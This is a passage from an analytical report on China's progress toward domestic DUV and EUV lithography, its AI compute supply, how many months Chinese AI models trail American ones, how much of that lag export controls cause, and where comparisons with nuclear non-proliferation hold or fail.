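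These first machines do not refute the June forecast, though some of the press treated them as if they did. The forecasters' date is for 7 nm chips in commercial quantities, and they had allowed for a machine like this one, citing Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production in 2027. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old. By contrast, James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, used 2038, the last year of the forecast range, as the date by which China would have a viable machine for 7 nm chips.

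In November SMEE displayed new machines for making chips and for packaging them. It claimed that over 90 per cent of the key components in the chipmaking models were Chinese and that volume production was beginning, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If that is true, SMEE depends less on imports than Aishengna does. But the share of Chinese components does not show how finely or reliably the machines print, and the rest may include the hardest parts to make.

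### A prototype that makes light but no chips

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had completed an EUV prototype early that year in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. Huawei was reportedly coordinating more than 3,000 researchers on the programme. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

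The light source is a sensible part to get working first, and it has been one of the hardest. In ASML's machines, a powerful laser hits tiny droplets of tin and turns them into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Most materials, including air and glass, absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror also absorbs some of the light, so little of it reaches the wafer, and a weak source makes every exposure slow.

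Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed a 15-watt light source of this kind at an industrial fair in the autumn of 2026. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that it was three to five years from mass production and that its power and long-term stability were major problems. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026).

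A 250-watt source is nearly seventeen times as powerful as a 15-watt one. If the 250-watt source let a machine expose 120 wafers an hour, the 15-watt source would allow about seven, ignoring the time spent moving wafers. Langdao's laser converts slightly more than 2 per cent of its 1,000 watts into EUV light. At 2 per cent, a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 12,500 watts, and engineers would have to deal with much more heat and tin debris.

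Langdao's product page lists a continuous running time of more than 100 hours. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that the specifications come from the company and may not describe the unit on display.

Two academic teams have published better figures, but each has solved only part of the problem. A group led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines.

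Korean specialists doubt that Langdao's source brings China much closer to making chips with EUV. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University. Ahn said that Esol, a Korean company that develops EUV sources for inspection equipment, could also say it had built a source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial production. China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, he said, and he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

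Ahn suspects that such announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, thinks that state-funded projects also need to show results and attract more money. These motives are plausible, but they would apply just as well to a real breakthrough, so the power figures are a better reason for doubt.

### From first light to volume production

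ASML took thirteen years to get from its first demonstration EUV machine to customers making chips in quantity. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began using that model commercially in 2019, to make 7 nm chips.

A prototype has to print a pattern once, but a production machine has to print it on more than a hundred wafers an hour, day and night, and place each layer within a nanometer or two of the last. JP Morgan Chase analysts made this point about Aishengna in July, saying that what matters in a factory is yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. A machine that meets its alignment target but breaks down every week is of little use, because each breakdown holds up the rest of the line.

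Engineers can find many of these faults only by running real wafers. When a chip fails, the cause may be the lithography machine, the light-sensitive coating or an etching step hours later, so the toolmaker and chipmaker have to trace it together. TSMC's head of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in ASML to keep the work going through its unprofitable years.

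Chinese toolmakers have less experienced partners. SMIC had revenue of $8 billion in 2024, while TSMC's was $122 billion in 2025. SMIC's yields on its best processes already seem to be low, which makes it harder to tell whether a new machine is causing defects and leaves fewer good wafers for testing. Controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment add to the problem. UBS thinks Chinese lithography machines are unlikely to sell abroad, according to now財經's *半導體丨瑞銀:中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備*, so their makers would have to learn almost entirely from Chinese factories.

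Besides the machines, China would need light-sensitive coatings. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of those used in KrF and immersion machines, and have barely begun research on coatings for EUV. If a domestic EUV machine needed Japanese coatings, China would still depend on Japan's export policy.

### Hired engineers, used parts and AI

China also has advantages that ASML lacked, including the knowledge of former ASML employees. Engineers on the Shenzhen project told Reuters that it would have been "nearly impossible" without that knowledge. In 2021, seven industry experts surveyed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, said China's main shortage in chipmaking equipment was skilled people. They considered it about as important as the shortages of investment, blueprints and machines to examine combined. Liang Mong Song, a former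 TSMC and Samsung engineer who brought colleagues with him, contributed a lot to SMIC's rise. ASML can limit who works on EUV, but it has little power over former staff once they are in China.

Second-hand parts also save time by letting researchers test one Chinese component at a time inside a machine that otherwise works. The Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries, including parts from Canon and Nikon equipment. About 100 recent graduates take components apart, copy them and receive bonuses when they put them back together successfully. Second-hand parts can't supply a production line, because ASML's main suppliers aren't allowed to sell EUV parts to anyone else. Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that ASML partly owns and that works only for ASML.

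AI may matter more, but its effect is the hardest to estimate. EUV machines rely on millions of lines of code, and Low, Turner and Dean think coding agents could already help write it. Better simulations would reduce the number of physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the remaining ones faster. But polishing mirrors would still take time, and testing whether a light source lasts a year would still take a year. If design and analysis account for half of the twelve years still needed on the most optimistic EUV match, and AI halves that time, the total falls to nine years and the date moves from 2037 to 2034.

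Money is also less of a constraint than it was for ASML, whose suppliers had to risk their own money on a technology that might never sell. China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase, and lithography is one of its stated targets. If Chinese companies end up wanting more than 100 EUV machines a year, as the forecasters think possible, toolmakers will have a far larger market than ASML had at first. Tsinghua University is working on a particle accelerator that would produce EUV light without tin, but it is still an academic project, and the accelerator's ring would be 100 to 150 meters around.

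We can allow for these advantages by assuming that China works at between one and one and a half times ASML's pace. Starting from the matched machines of 2025, it would start making 7 nm chips in quantity with domestic immersion machines between about 2030 and 2036, and 5 nm chips with domestic EUV machines between about 2033 and 2039. The factor of one and a half is a guess. Inexperienced suppliers could easily use up the time that hired engineers save, and a failure in one component, such as the mirrors, could delay EUV well into the 2040s.

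### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmakers?

The Chinese government wanted its own lithography machines and began subsidising their development long before the US tried to restrict China's access to foreign ones. It gave SMEE its first assignment in 2002. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that a long-term science plan named lithography as a strategic technology in 2006. The 2008 programme and Made in China 2025 followed.

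The controls changed demand for Chinese machines. For nearly two decades SMEE had public money but few customers, because chipmakers could buy ASML machines that gave better yields and processed more wafers an hour. As late as 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate" a domestic machine in its factories.

The newer companies appeared after the controls began. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and turned to the domestic equipment industry. SiCarrier was founded in 2021, its subsidiary Yuliangsheng in 2022 and Aishengna in 2023. Chinese factories also bought more from domestic suppliers, whose share of their equipment purchases rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in the three years to 2025. YMTC, a memory maker, got about half its equipment from American suppliers before export restrictions hit it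 in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories equipped mostly with Chinese tools.

Some of that rise came from Beijing pressing chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. From the end of 2025 it required them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. But Beijing would have found such a rule much harder to impose if chipmakers had still been free to buy everything abroad.

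Lithography has gained least from this shift. Chinese firms supplied over 40 per cent of etching and deposition equipment in 2025 but only 18 per cent of lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. One reason may be that ASML can still sell some immersion machines to China, so chipmakers don't yet need a worse domestic one. The MATCH Act would end those sales to the leading chipmakers. That would make machines scarcer for several years, but it would give Aishengna customers who have no other supplier.

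The 凤凰网 article claims that foreign embargoes can cut twenty or thirty years of development to a fraction of that time, but it gives no example. The closest thing to evidence is that Yuliangsheng had an immersion prototype within about three years of its founding, while SMEE spent more than twenty years without getting an immersion machine into a factory. The comparison makes Yuliangsheng's progress look more impressive than it was, because the company could recruit experienced engineers from Huawei and study machines ASML had already sold to China. The controls have probably brought forward a domestic immersion machine by some years, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate how many.

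Even if the controls greatly sped up China's development of its own EUV machines, they would still have delayed its production of chips made with EUV, because without them China could have bought the machines from ASML. If SMIC had kept its earlier lag behind TSMC, it would have reached 5 nm in about 2024 using ASML's machines. With domestic EUV machines it might do so between 2033 and 2039, nine to fifteen years later, though multi-patterning could give it chips of similar density sooner. However, the controls may have brought forward the date when China no longer needs ASML, since it would have had much less reason to develop its own EUV machines if it could buy them freely.

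## How far a shortage of chips sets back Chinese AI models

Lithography limits how many good chips China can make, but Chinese laboratories also import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. Their models trail the leading American ones by roughly four to eight months, according to the best measurements of 2026. Controls probably account for two to four of those months. That estimate depends on how fast ideas spread between laboratories, and on how much Chinese companies would have spent on chips if they could have bought them freely.

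### How much compute China has

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from supply that China has roughly 2.8 million. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino started from demand and reached nearly the same number. He estimated that China needs the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s to train its models and about 430,000 more to serve their users, or at least 558,000 in total. He then assumed that China uses only a fifth of its chips at any time, because the rest are in reserve, in transit or idle between runs, which implies a total of about 2.8 million.

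The one-fifth figure is based on conversations and on the range that others commonly propose. If it were two-fifths, the total would be 1.4 million, so the match between the two articles is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right within an order of magnitude.

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025. If the average one was as good as an H100, the United States would have about five times China's compute, which is also the AI Futures Project's ratio for 2024.

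Legal imports used to be China's main source of AI chips. In 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. But most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to stay under American limits. An H20 does only about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic, so a million H20s would be worth about 150,000 H100s for training. H20s are better at serving users, which depends more on memory. The licensed H200s of 2026 have changed little so far. If the 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong reached Chinese data centres, they would add about a fifth to China's compute.

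Huawei's output is growing, but outsiders don't know how fast. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Nikkei put China's actual output in early 2026 at under 20,000 a month. Huawei's accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI concludes that China will not close the chip gap this decade, even if Huawei keeps to its roadmap and China's memory makers meet their targets. Huawei's first accelerator with stacked layers of logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

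Huawei got some of its chips from TSMC through intermediaries that hid the real customer. Officials told CSIS in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about a million accelerators, five times Huawei's reported output for 2024.

Smuggling has grown into a major source of chips. Epoch AI estimated that tens of thousands of high-performance chips were smuggled in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate 700,000 to 1.1 million for 2026, most of them presumably at least as fast as an H100. That would equal a quarter or more of the 2.8 million.

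Renting may add more compute than smuggling does. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by over 60 per cent. On a base equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, that would add another 1.7 million. The figure is an estimate of what is possible, not a count, and the licensing rule of November 2026 should reduce it.

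### How far the models trail

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. Late in 2025 the leading Chinese models scored about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the nine-point gap amounts to nearly eight months. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, or two and a half months.

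The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar result for a newer model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It used a method from school testing in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions:

chance of solving a task = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimated each model's ability from all its results and compared DeepSeek V4 with earlier American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before DeepSeek V4 came out. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, and DeepSeek V4 was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5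 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model, DeepSeek V4, looked only two months behind. Many public tests are now so easy that good models get similar scores. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition, compared with 100 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Easy tests may also have narrowed the 2.7 per cent gap in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity.

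The pattern repeated in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The model finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a flagship until June, on a popular public ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead had collapsed. Less than a week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A model that pleases users in conversation can still be far behind at long technical tasks.

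Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has three trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index when it came out in October. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it took 93 days to match one American model but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best on that index.

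The strongest evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from tests in which models try to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new networks as the Anthropic model, which dates from June, putting it about four months behind. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January on Epoch AI's index. Neither the July estimate nor the Epoch AI average covers only Chinese models, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

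A lag of four to eight months fits these results better than near parity does. The true lag could be longer, because this estimate is based on public releases and American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

### From missing chips to months

A simple formula converts a shortage of compute into time. Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. If a follower has the same algorithms as the leader but fewer chips, it reaches a given level of effective compute later:

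years behind = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. In this model, if the leader's effective compute grows 27-fold a year, a compute ratio of 27 means the follower is one year behind.

The 27 is the product of two annual growth rates, 4.5 for compute and 6 for algorithms. Epoch AI's estimates of compute rise from 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3.5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, which is growth of about 4.3 times a year, close to the 4.5 used here. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so a given result needs a sixth of the compute a year later. With a tenfold shortage, the follower is ln(10) ÷ ln(4.5 × 6) = 0.70 years behind, or a little over eight months. Without any gain from algorithms,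 it is ln(10) ÷ ln(4.5) = 1.53 years behind.

| Compute ratio | Algorithms spread at once | Algorithms arrive six months late | No gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 30 | 12 months | 16 months | 27 months |

Because the result depends on the logarithm of the chip ratio, errors in counting chips change it fairly little. If the true ratio is three times the estimate, the result changes by only four months. This is useful because nobody can count China's chips to better than an order of magnitude.

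Errors about algorithms matter more. The formula assumes that the follower learns every improvement as soon as the leader does. If its algorithms always trail the leader's by as long as its models do, a tenfold shortage of chips puts it a year and a half behind. That is the same delay as if algorithms never improved, because in this case the leader's progress in algorithms doesn't help the follower catch up.

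Some improvements also work better in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's made-up example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A follower with smaller training runs gets less from such a technique even if it knows it. If the follower's efficiency tripled while the leader's quadrupled, a tenfold chip shortage would in effect become thirteenfold, and the lag would grow by a month.

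The formula also assumes that the ratio between the two sides stays constant and that both put the same share of their chips into their best model. The second assumption is doubtful. If China's government pooled the country's chips, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, it would have half to two-thirds as much compute as the leading American company, and the formula would give a lag of only about 1.5 to 2.5 months.

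### Testing the formula against real models

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is a convenient test of the formula because Epoch AI has estimated both its training compute and its ability. Its training used about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, while a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, almost 16 times as many. The formula predicts a lag of ten months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 for ability, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, so the observed lag was about seven months.

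One possible reason for the difference is that Moonshot learned from its rivals' models. A laboratory can ask a stronger model millions of questions and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. This saves much of the work of finding good training data and methods. The German broadcaster DW reports American accusations of intellectual property theft as Chinese models have caught up. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, it would reduce the lag from a tenfold shortage from eight months to four. Distillation can't take a follower much beyond the models it copies, and the follower has to wait until it can query them.

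Estimates of American training compute may also be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 in early 2025. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

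Kaplan's data also show how much a laboratory can gain after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

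Chinese models fit this account. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3, trained with 3.4 × 10^24 operations, scored 136 on Epoch AI's index. Less than eight months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly nine points higher with about a quarter more compute. Some of that gain may have come from what Moonshot learned from other laboratories.

China could complete a run of 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, Corvino's 128,000 H100-equivalents would finish one in about 23 days. If five laboratories shared the chips equally, each would need almost four months. A company with only the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese internet firms reportedly received would need nearly ten months.

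The largest models may need more compute. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan wrote of "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26. Nesov's illustrative figure for Fable 5.0 was 3 × 10^26. A training run of that size would take one of the five Chinese laboratories almost a year, and by then the American leaders would have moved on to newer models.

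If training compute at the frontier is no longer growing 4.5 times a year, the formula's denominator is smaller and the estimated delay is longer. With no growth in compute and sixfold annual growth from algorithms, a tenfold shortage delays China by 15 months instead of eight. But the shortage would also be easier to overcome, because China would not need more chips each year to train a model of the same size as the leader's, and its laboratories would soon have more than a tenth of the chips they need for that.

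### Training, research and serving users

Besides training final models, laboratories use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better algorithms. A chip shortage can therefore slow the discovery of algorithms that would let them do more with the chips they have. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

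One way to estimate this effect is a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal research labour, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would progress at 35 per cent of the leader's speed, and one with a fifth would progress at 48 per cent. A laboratory could offset a tenfold shortage of compute with 6.6 times the leader's research labour. This makes research labour more useful than it is in the AI Futures Project's model. Neither model's numbers come from Chinese laboratories, and much of the labour now comes from AI agents, which also need chips.

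A Chinese laboratory working entirely alone at 35 per cent of the leader's speed would improve its algorithms by a factor of 1.9 a year, while the leader improved its own by a factor of six. After two years, the difference would be as large as a tenfold shortage of chips. The measured lag has not grown at that rate, so Chinese laboratories must be getting many of their improvements from elsewhere, through published papers, distillation and hired researchers. They would lose some of these improvements if American laboratories published less and kept their best models to themselves for longer.

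Serving users takes the most chips, more than three-quarters of the compute China needs in Corvino's minimum estimate. Having too few chips for this means slower answers, limits on use and less revenue to pay for the next model, but it doesn't directly delay that model. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because training also requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts.

So far the shortage has not made Chinese models expensive to use. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks; its costs ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI ran the open-weight model on Nvidia H200s and B200s, as any customer outside China can. Export controls can't limit how widely foreigners use Chinese models, though Chinese companies earn little when others supply the chips.

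### How soon each control takes effect

An embargo would leave China with the chips it already owns, so suppose its training compute stayed constant while the leader's kept growing 4.5 times a year and new algorithms spread immediately. The ratio of the leader's compute to China's would then grow 4.5-fold each year, adding ln(4.5) ÷ ln(27) = 0.46 years, or five and a half months, to China's lag annually. At that rate, even a perfect embargo on finished chips would take a year or two to double the current lag of China's models.

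Actual embargoes have been even slower to take effect. The October 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 in China for another year, and Chinese laboratories kept training models on those chips long after the US government banned their sale there.

| Control | When it starts to hurt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rented foreign compute | Weeks to months | The provider can close the account, and the customer owns no chips |
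| Finished AI chips | One to two years | Installed chips keep working while the leader buys newer ones |
| Contract manufacturing | Almost at once, for about two years | Huawei needed that long to move Ascend production from TSMC to China |
| New immersion DUV machines | Around 2030 | Chinese factories already own about 350 |
| EUV machines | About five years after the 2019 refusal | SMIC could make 7 nm chips without them but not keep pace at 5 nm |

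The dates are inferences from past cases and the machine counts above, and stockpiling or smuggling would push them back. Their order matters more for policy. A government that expects decisive advances in AI by 2028 would gain most from controls on chips and cloud access, because new restrictions on lithography would hardly affect the number of chips in Chinese data centres before then. If it is more worried about the 2030s, it should give more weight to controls on lithography machines.

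Cloud controls take effect quickly but cause only a short delay. If rented capacity adds 60 per cent to China's compute, losing all of it would multiply the compute ratio by 1.6, which the formula converts to a delay of just under two months.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

China was behind in AI before the United States restricted any chips. DW writes that it was once up to five years behind, but gives no date. Asia Society's estimate of an earlier lag of 12 to 14 months is more useful. Chinese laboratories that trained models in 2023 could still use chips bought before the October 2022 rule, or H800s, which the rule allowed. Most of their lag must therefore have had other causes, such as a later start and less experience with large training runs. Those causes have since faded, while the chip rules have become stricter. The lag has shrunk, but the controls may now be responsible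 for a larger share of it.

The formula gives a rough estimate of that share. By the AI Futures Project's figures, Chinese companies spend a quarter as much as American ones and the controls raise the cost of their compute by 60 per cent, so they get 1 ÷ (4 × 1.6), or about a sixth, of the Americans' compute. Without controls, the same money would buy a quarter. Cutting the American advantage from 6.4 times to 4 times would shorten China's lag by 0.14 years, so at constant spending the controls delay China by a little under two months.

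But Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought the best chips openly. If they had spent twice as much, the controls would account for about four months of the lag. If they had matched American spending, the controls would account for nearly seven months, almost the whole lag. Matching it seems unlikely given the size of American budgets. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in the latest Stanford index, according to Caixin Global.

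An estimate of two to four months assumes that algorithms spread immediately. With no gain from algorithms, the same two cases give four and nine months. Nine months is longer than most measurements of the entire lag, which suggests that either Chinese companies would not have doubled their spending or algorithms do spread. The estimate leaves out the effects of slower research, which could increase it, and of distillation, which has probably hidden some of the setback.

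Since January 2026, Beijing itself has caused part of the shortage. Under the formula, putting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into Chinese data centres would shorten the lag by about three weeks. Beijing seems to value a protected market for Huawei more than this gain.

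## Where the comparison between bombs and chips holds and where it fails

Export controls delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by about two years and probably delay Chinese AI laboratories by two to four months. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that chip controls are much weaker. Pakistan was delayed once on the way to a fixed goal, whereas Chinese laboratories are delayed again with each generation of models for as long as they are short of chips.

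### Chips as the new uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) says governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) draws a more exact analogy. It compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant, which makes chips more like the equipment than the uranium.

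*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty modelled on nuclear agreements. Only countries that joined, tracked their best chips and accepted an international agency's safeguards could buy such chips in large numbers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Their topics are the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules, so they offer little help in estimating how many years a refusal to supply technology delays a rival. Hatz defends the comparison even where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

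### A finishing line and a moving frontier

Building a first bomb requires a long but finite list of tasks. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes a 2006 study in which Robert Harney and colleagues counted 196 tasks between a stock of uranium concentrate and a uranium weapon. They estimated that the work would take six and a half years, or five in a crash programme. Once a state finishes, a supplier's refusal can no longer delay its first bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

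Bomb material also remains usable for decades. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s, and in 2002 it still had 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a laboratory that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new ones. If it can get only weaker chips, it is at a disadvantage in every training run. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

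In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that better algorithms can also ease a chip shortage. A country with the latest algorithms and only a tenth of the necessary chips could match a given American model about 15 months late, but by then the Americans would have a better one. Chip controls therefore can't withhold any particular ability for long, though they can help decide who has the best model at a given moment. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, want to withhold a particular ability, that of building a bomb.

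AI would be more like the bomb if it also had a threshold. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its first developer a lasting advantage, but calls the idea unproven.

The comparison fails most clearly on copying. A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, and Pakistan, working from Khan's stolen drawings, needed about a decade to enrich enough uranium. Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Once the weights are released, anyone with moderate skill and enough chips can run the model without training it. If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would catch up until the next one came out.

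### Suppliers, visibility and the size of the target

Suppliers of nuclear goods have rarely had a monopoly. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a 2019 count that Sastry and colleagues cite, and one willing seller can be enough. Buyers can also help each other. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) describe how North Korea apparently gave Pakistan missile technology in return for centrifuge technology, and warn that such exchanges could eventually make export controls irrelevant. China cannot get EUV machines through a similar exchange, because only ASML makes them.

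Finished chips are harder to control than the machines that make them. They pass through distributors, server makers and cloud companies in many countries, so controlling them is more like the NSG's old problem of controlling vacuum pumps and machine tools. AI Frontiers cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips as evidence that AI has no input as easy to withhold as uranium or plutonium. This overstates how easy uranium was to withhold. Groves tried to corner the world's ore, but Soviet prospectors found their own once Stalin pursued it regardless of expense.

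Uranium enrichment plants have become easier to hide. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge with a modern one. Oak Ridge had 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. A single EUV chipmaking machine costs more than $200 million, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. A factory full of them is hard to hide. The first Soviet centrifuge plant stayed secret for 34 years, while reporters described China's EUV prototype within a year of its completion.

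Individual chips, however, are harder to detect than nuclear material. Sastry et al. and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) both note that chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. Foreign governments would probably notice a Chinese EUV production line long before they could say how many AI chips China has.

Kemp argues that nuclear controls became less effective because the technologies for making nuclear weapons "have remained static" while states' own abilities grew (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). AI and TSMC's manufacturing keep advancing. But ASML's 2019 EUV machine is as fixed a target as the centrifuge of 1960, and China gets closer to it every year, even if the leading factories have moved on. Lithography controls could therefore lose their effect in the way Kemp describes, though they would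 still have delayed China in reaching each generation of chips in the meantime.

China is also far richer than the states that suppliers tried to stop after 1970. Iraq spent $7 billion to $12 billion on its failed nuclear programme, by the higher estimates, while China's national chip fund has about $48 billion available. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. China can also retaliate. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that Washington softened its technology policy out of fear of Beijing's controls on rare earths.

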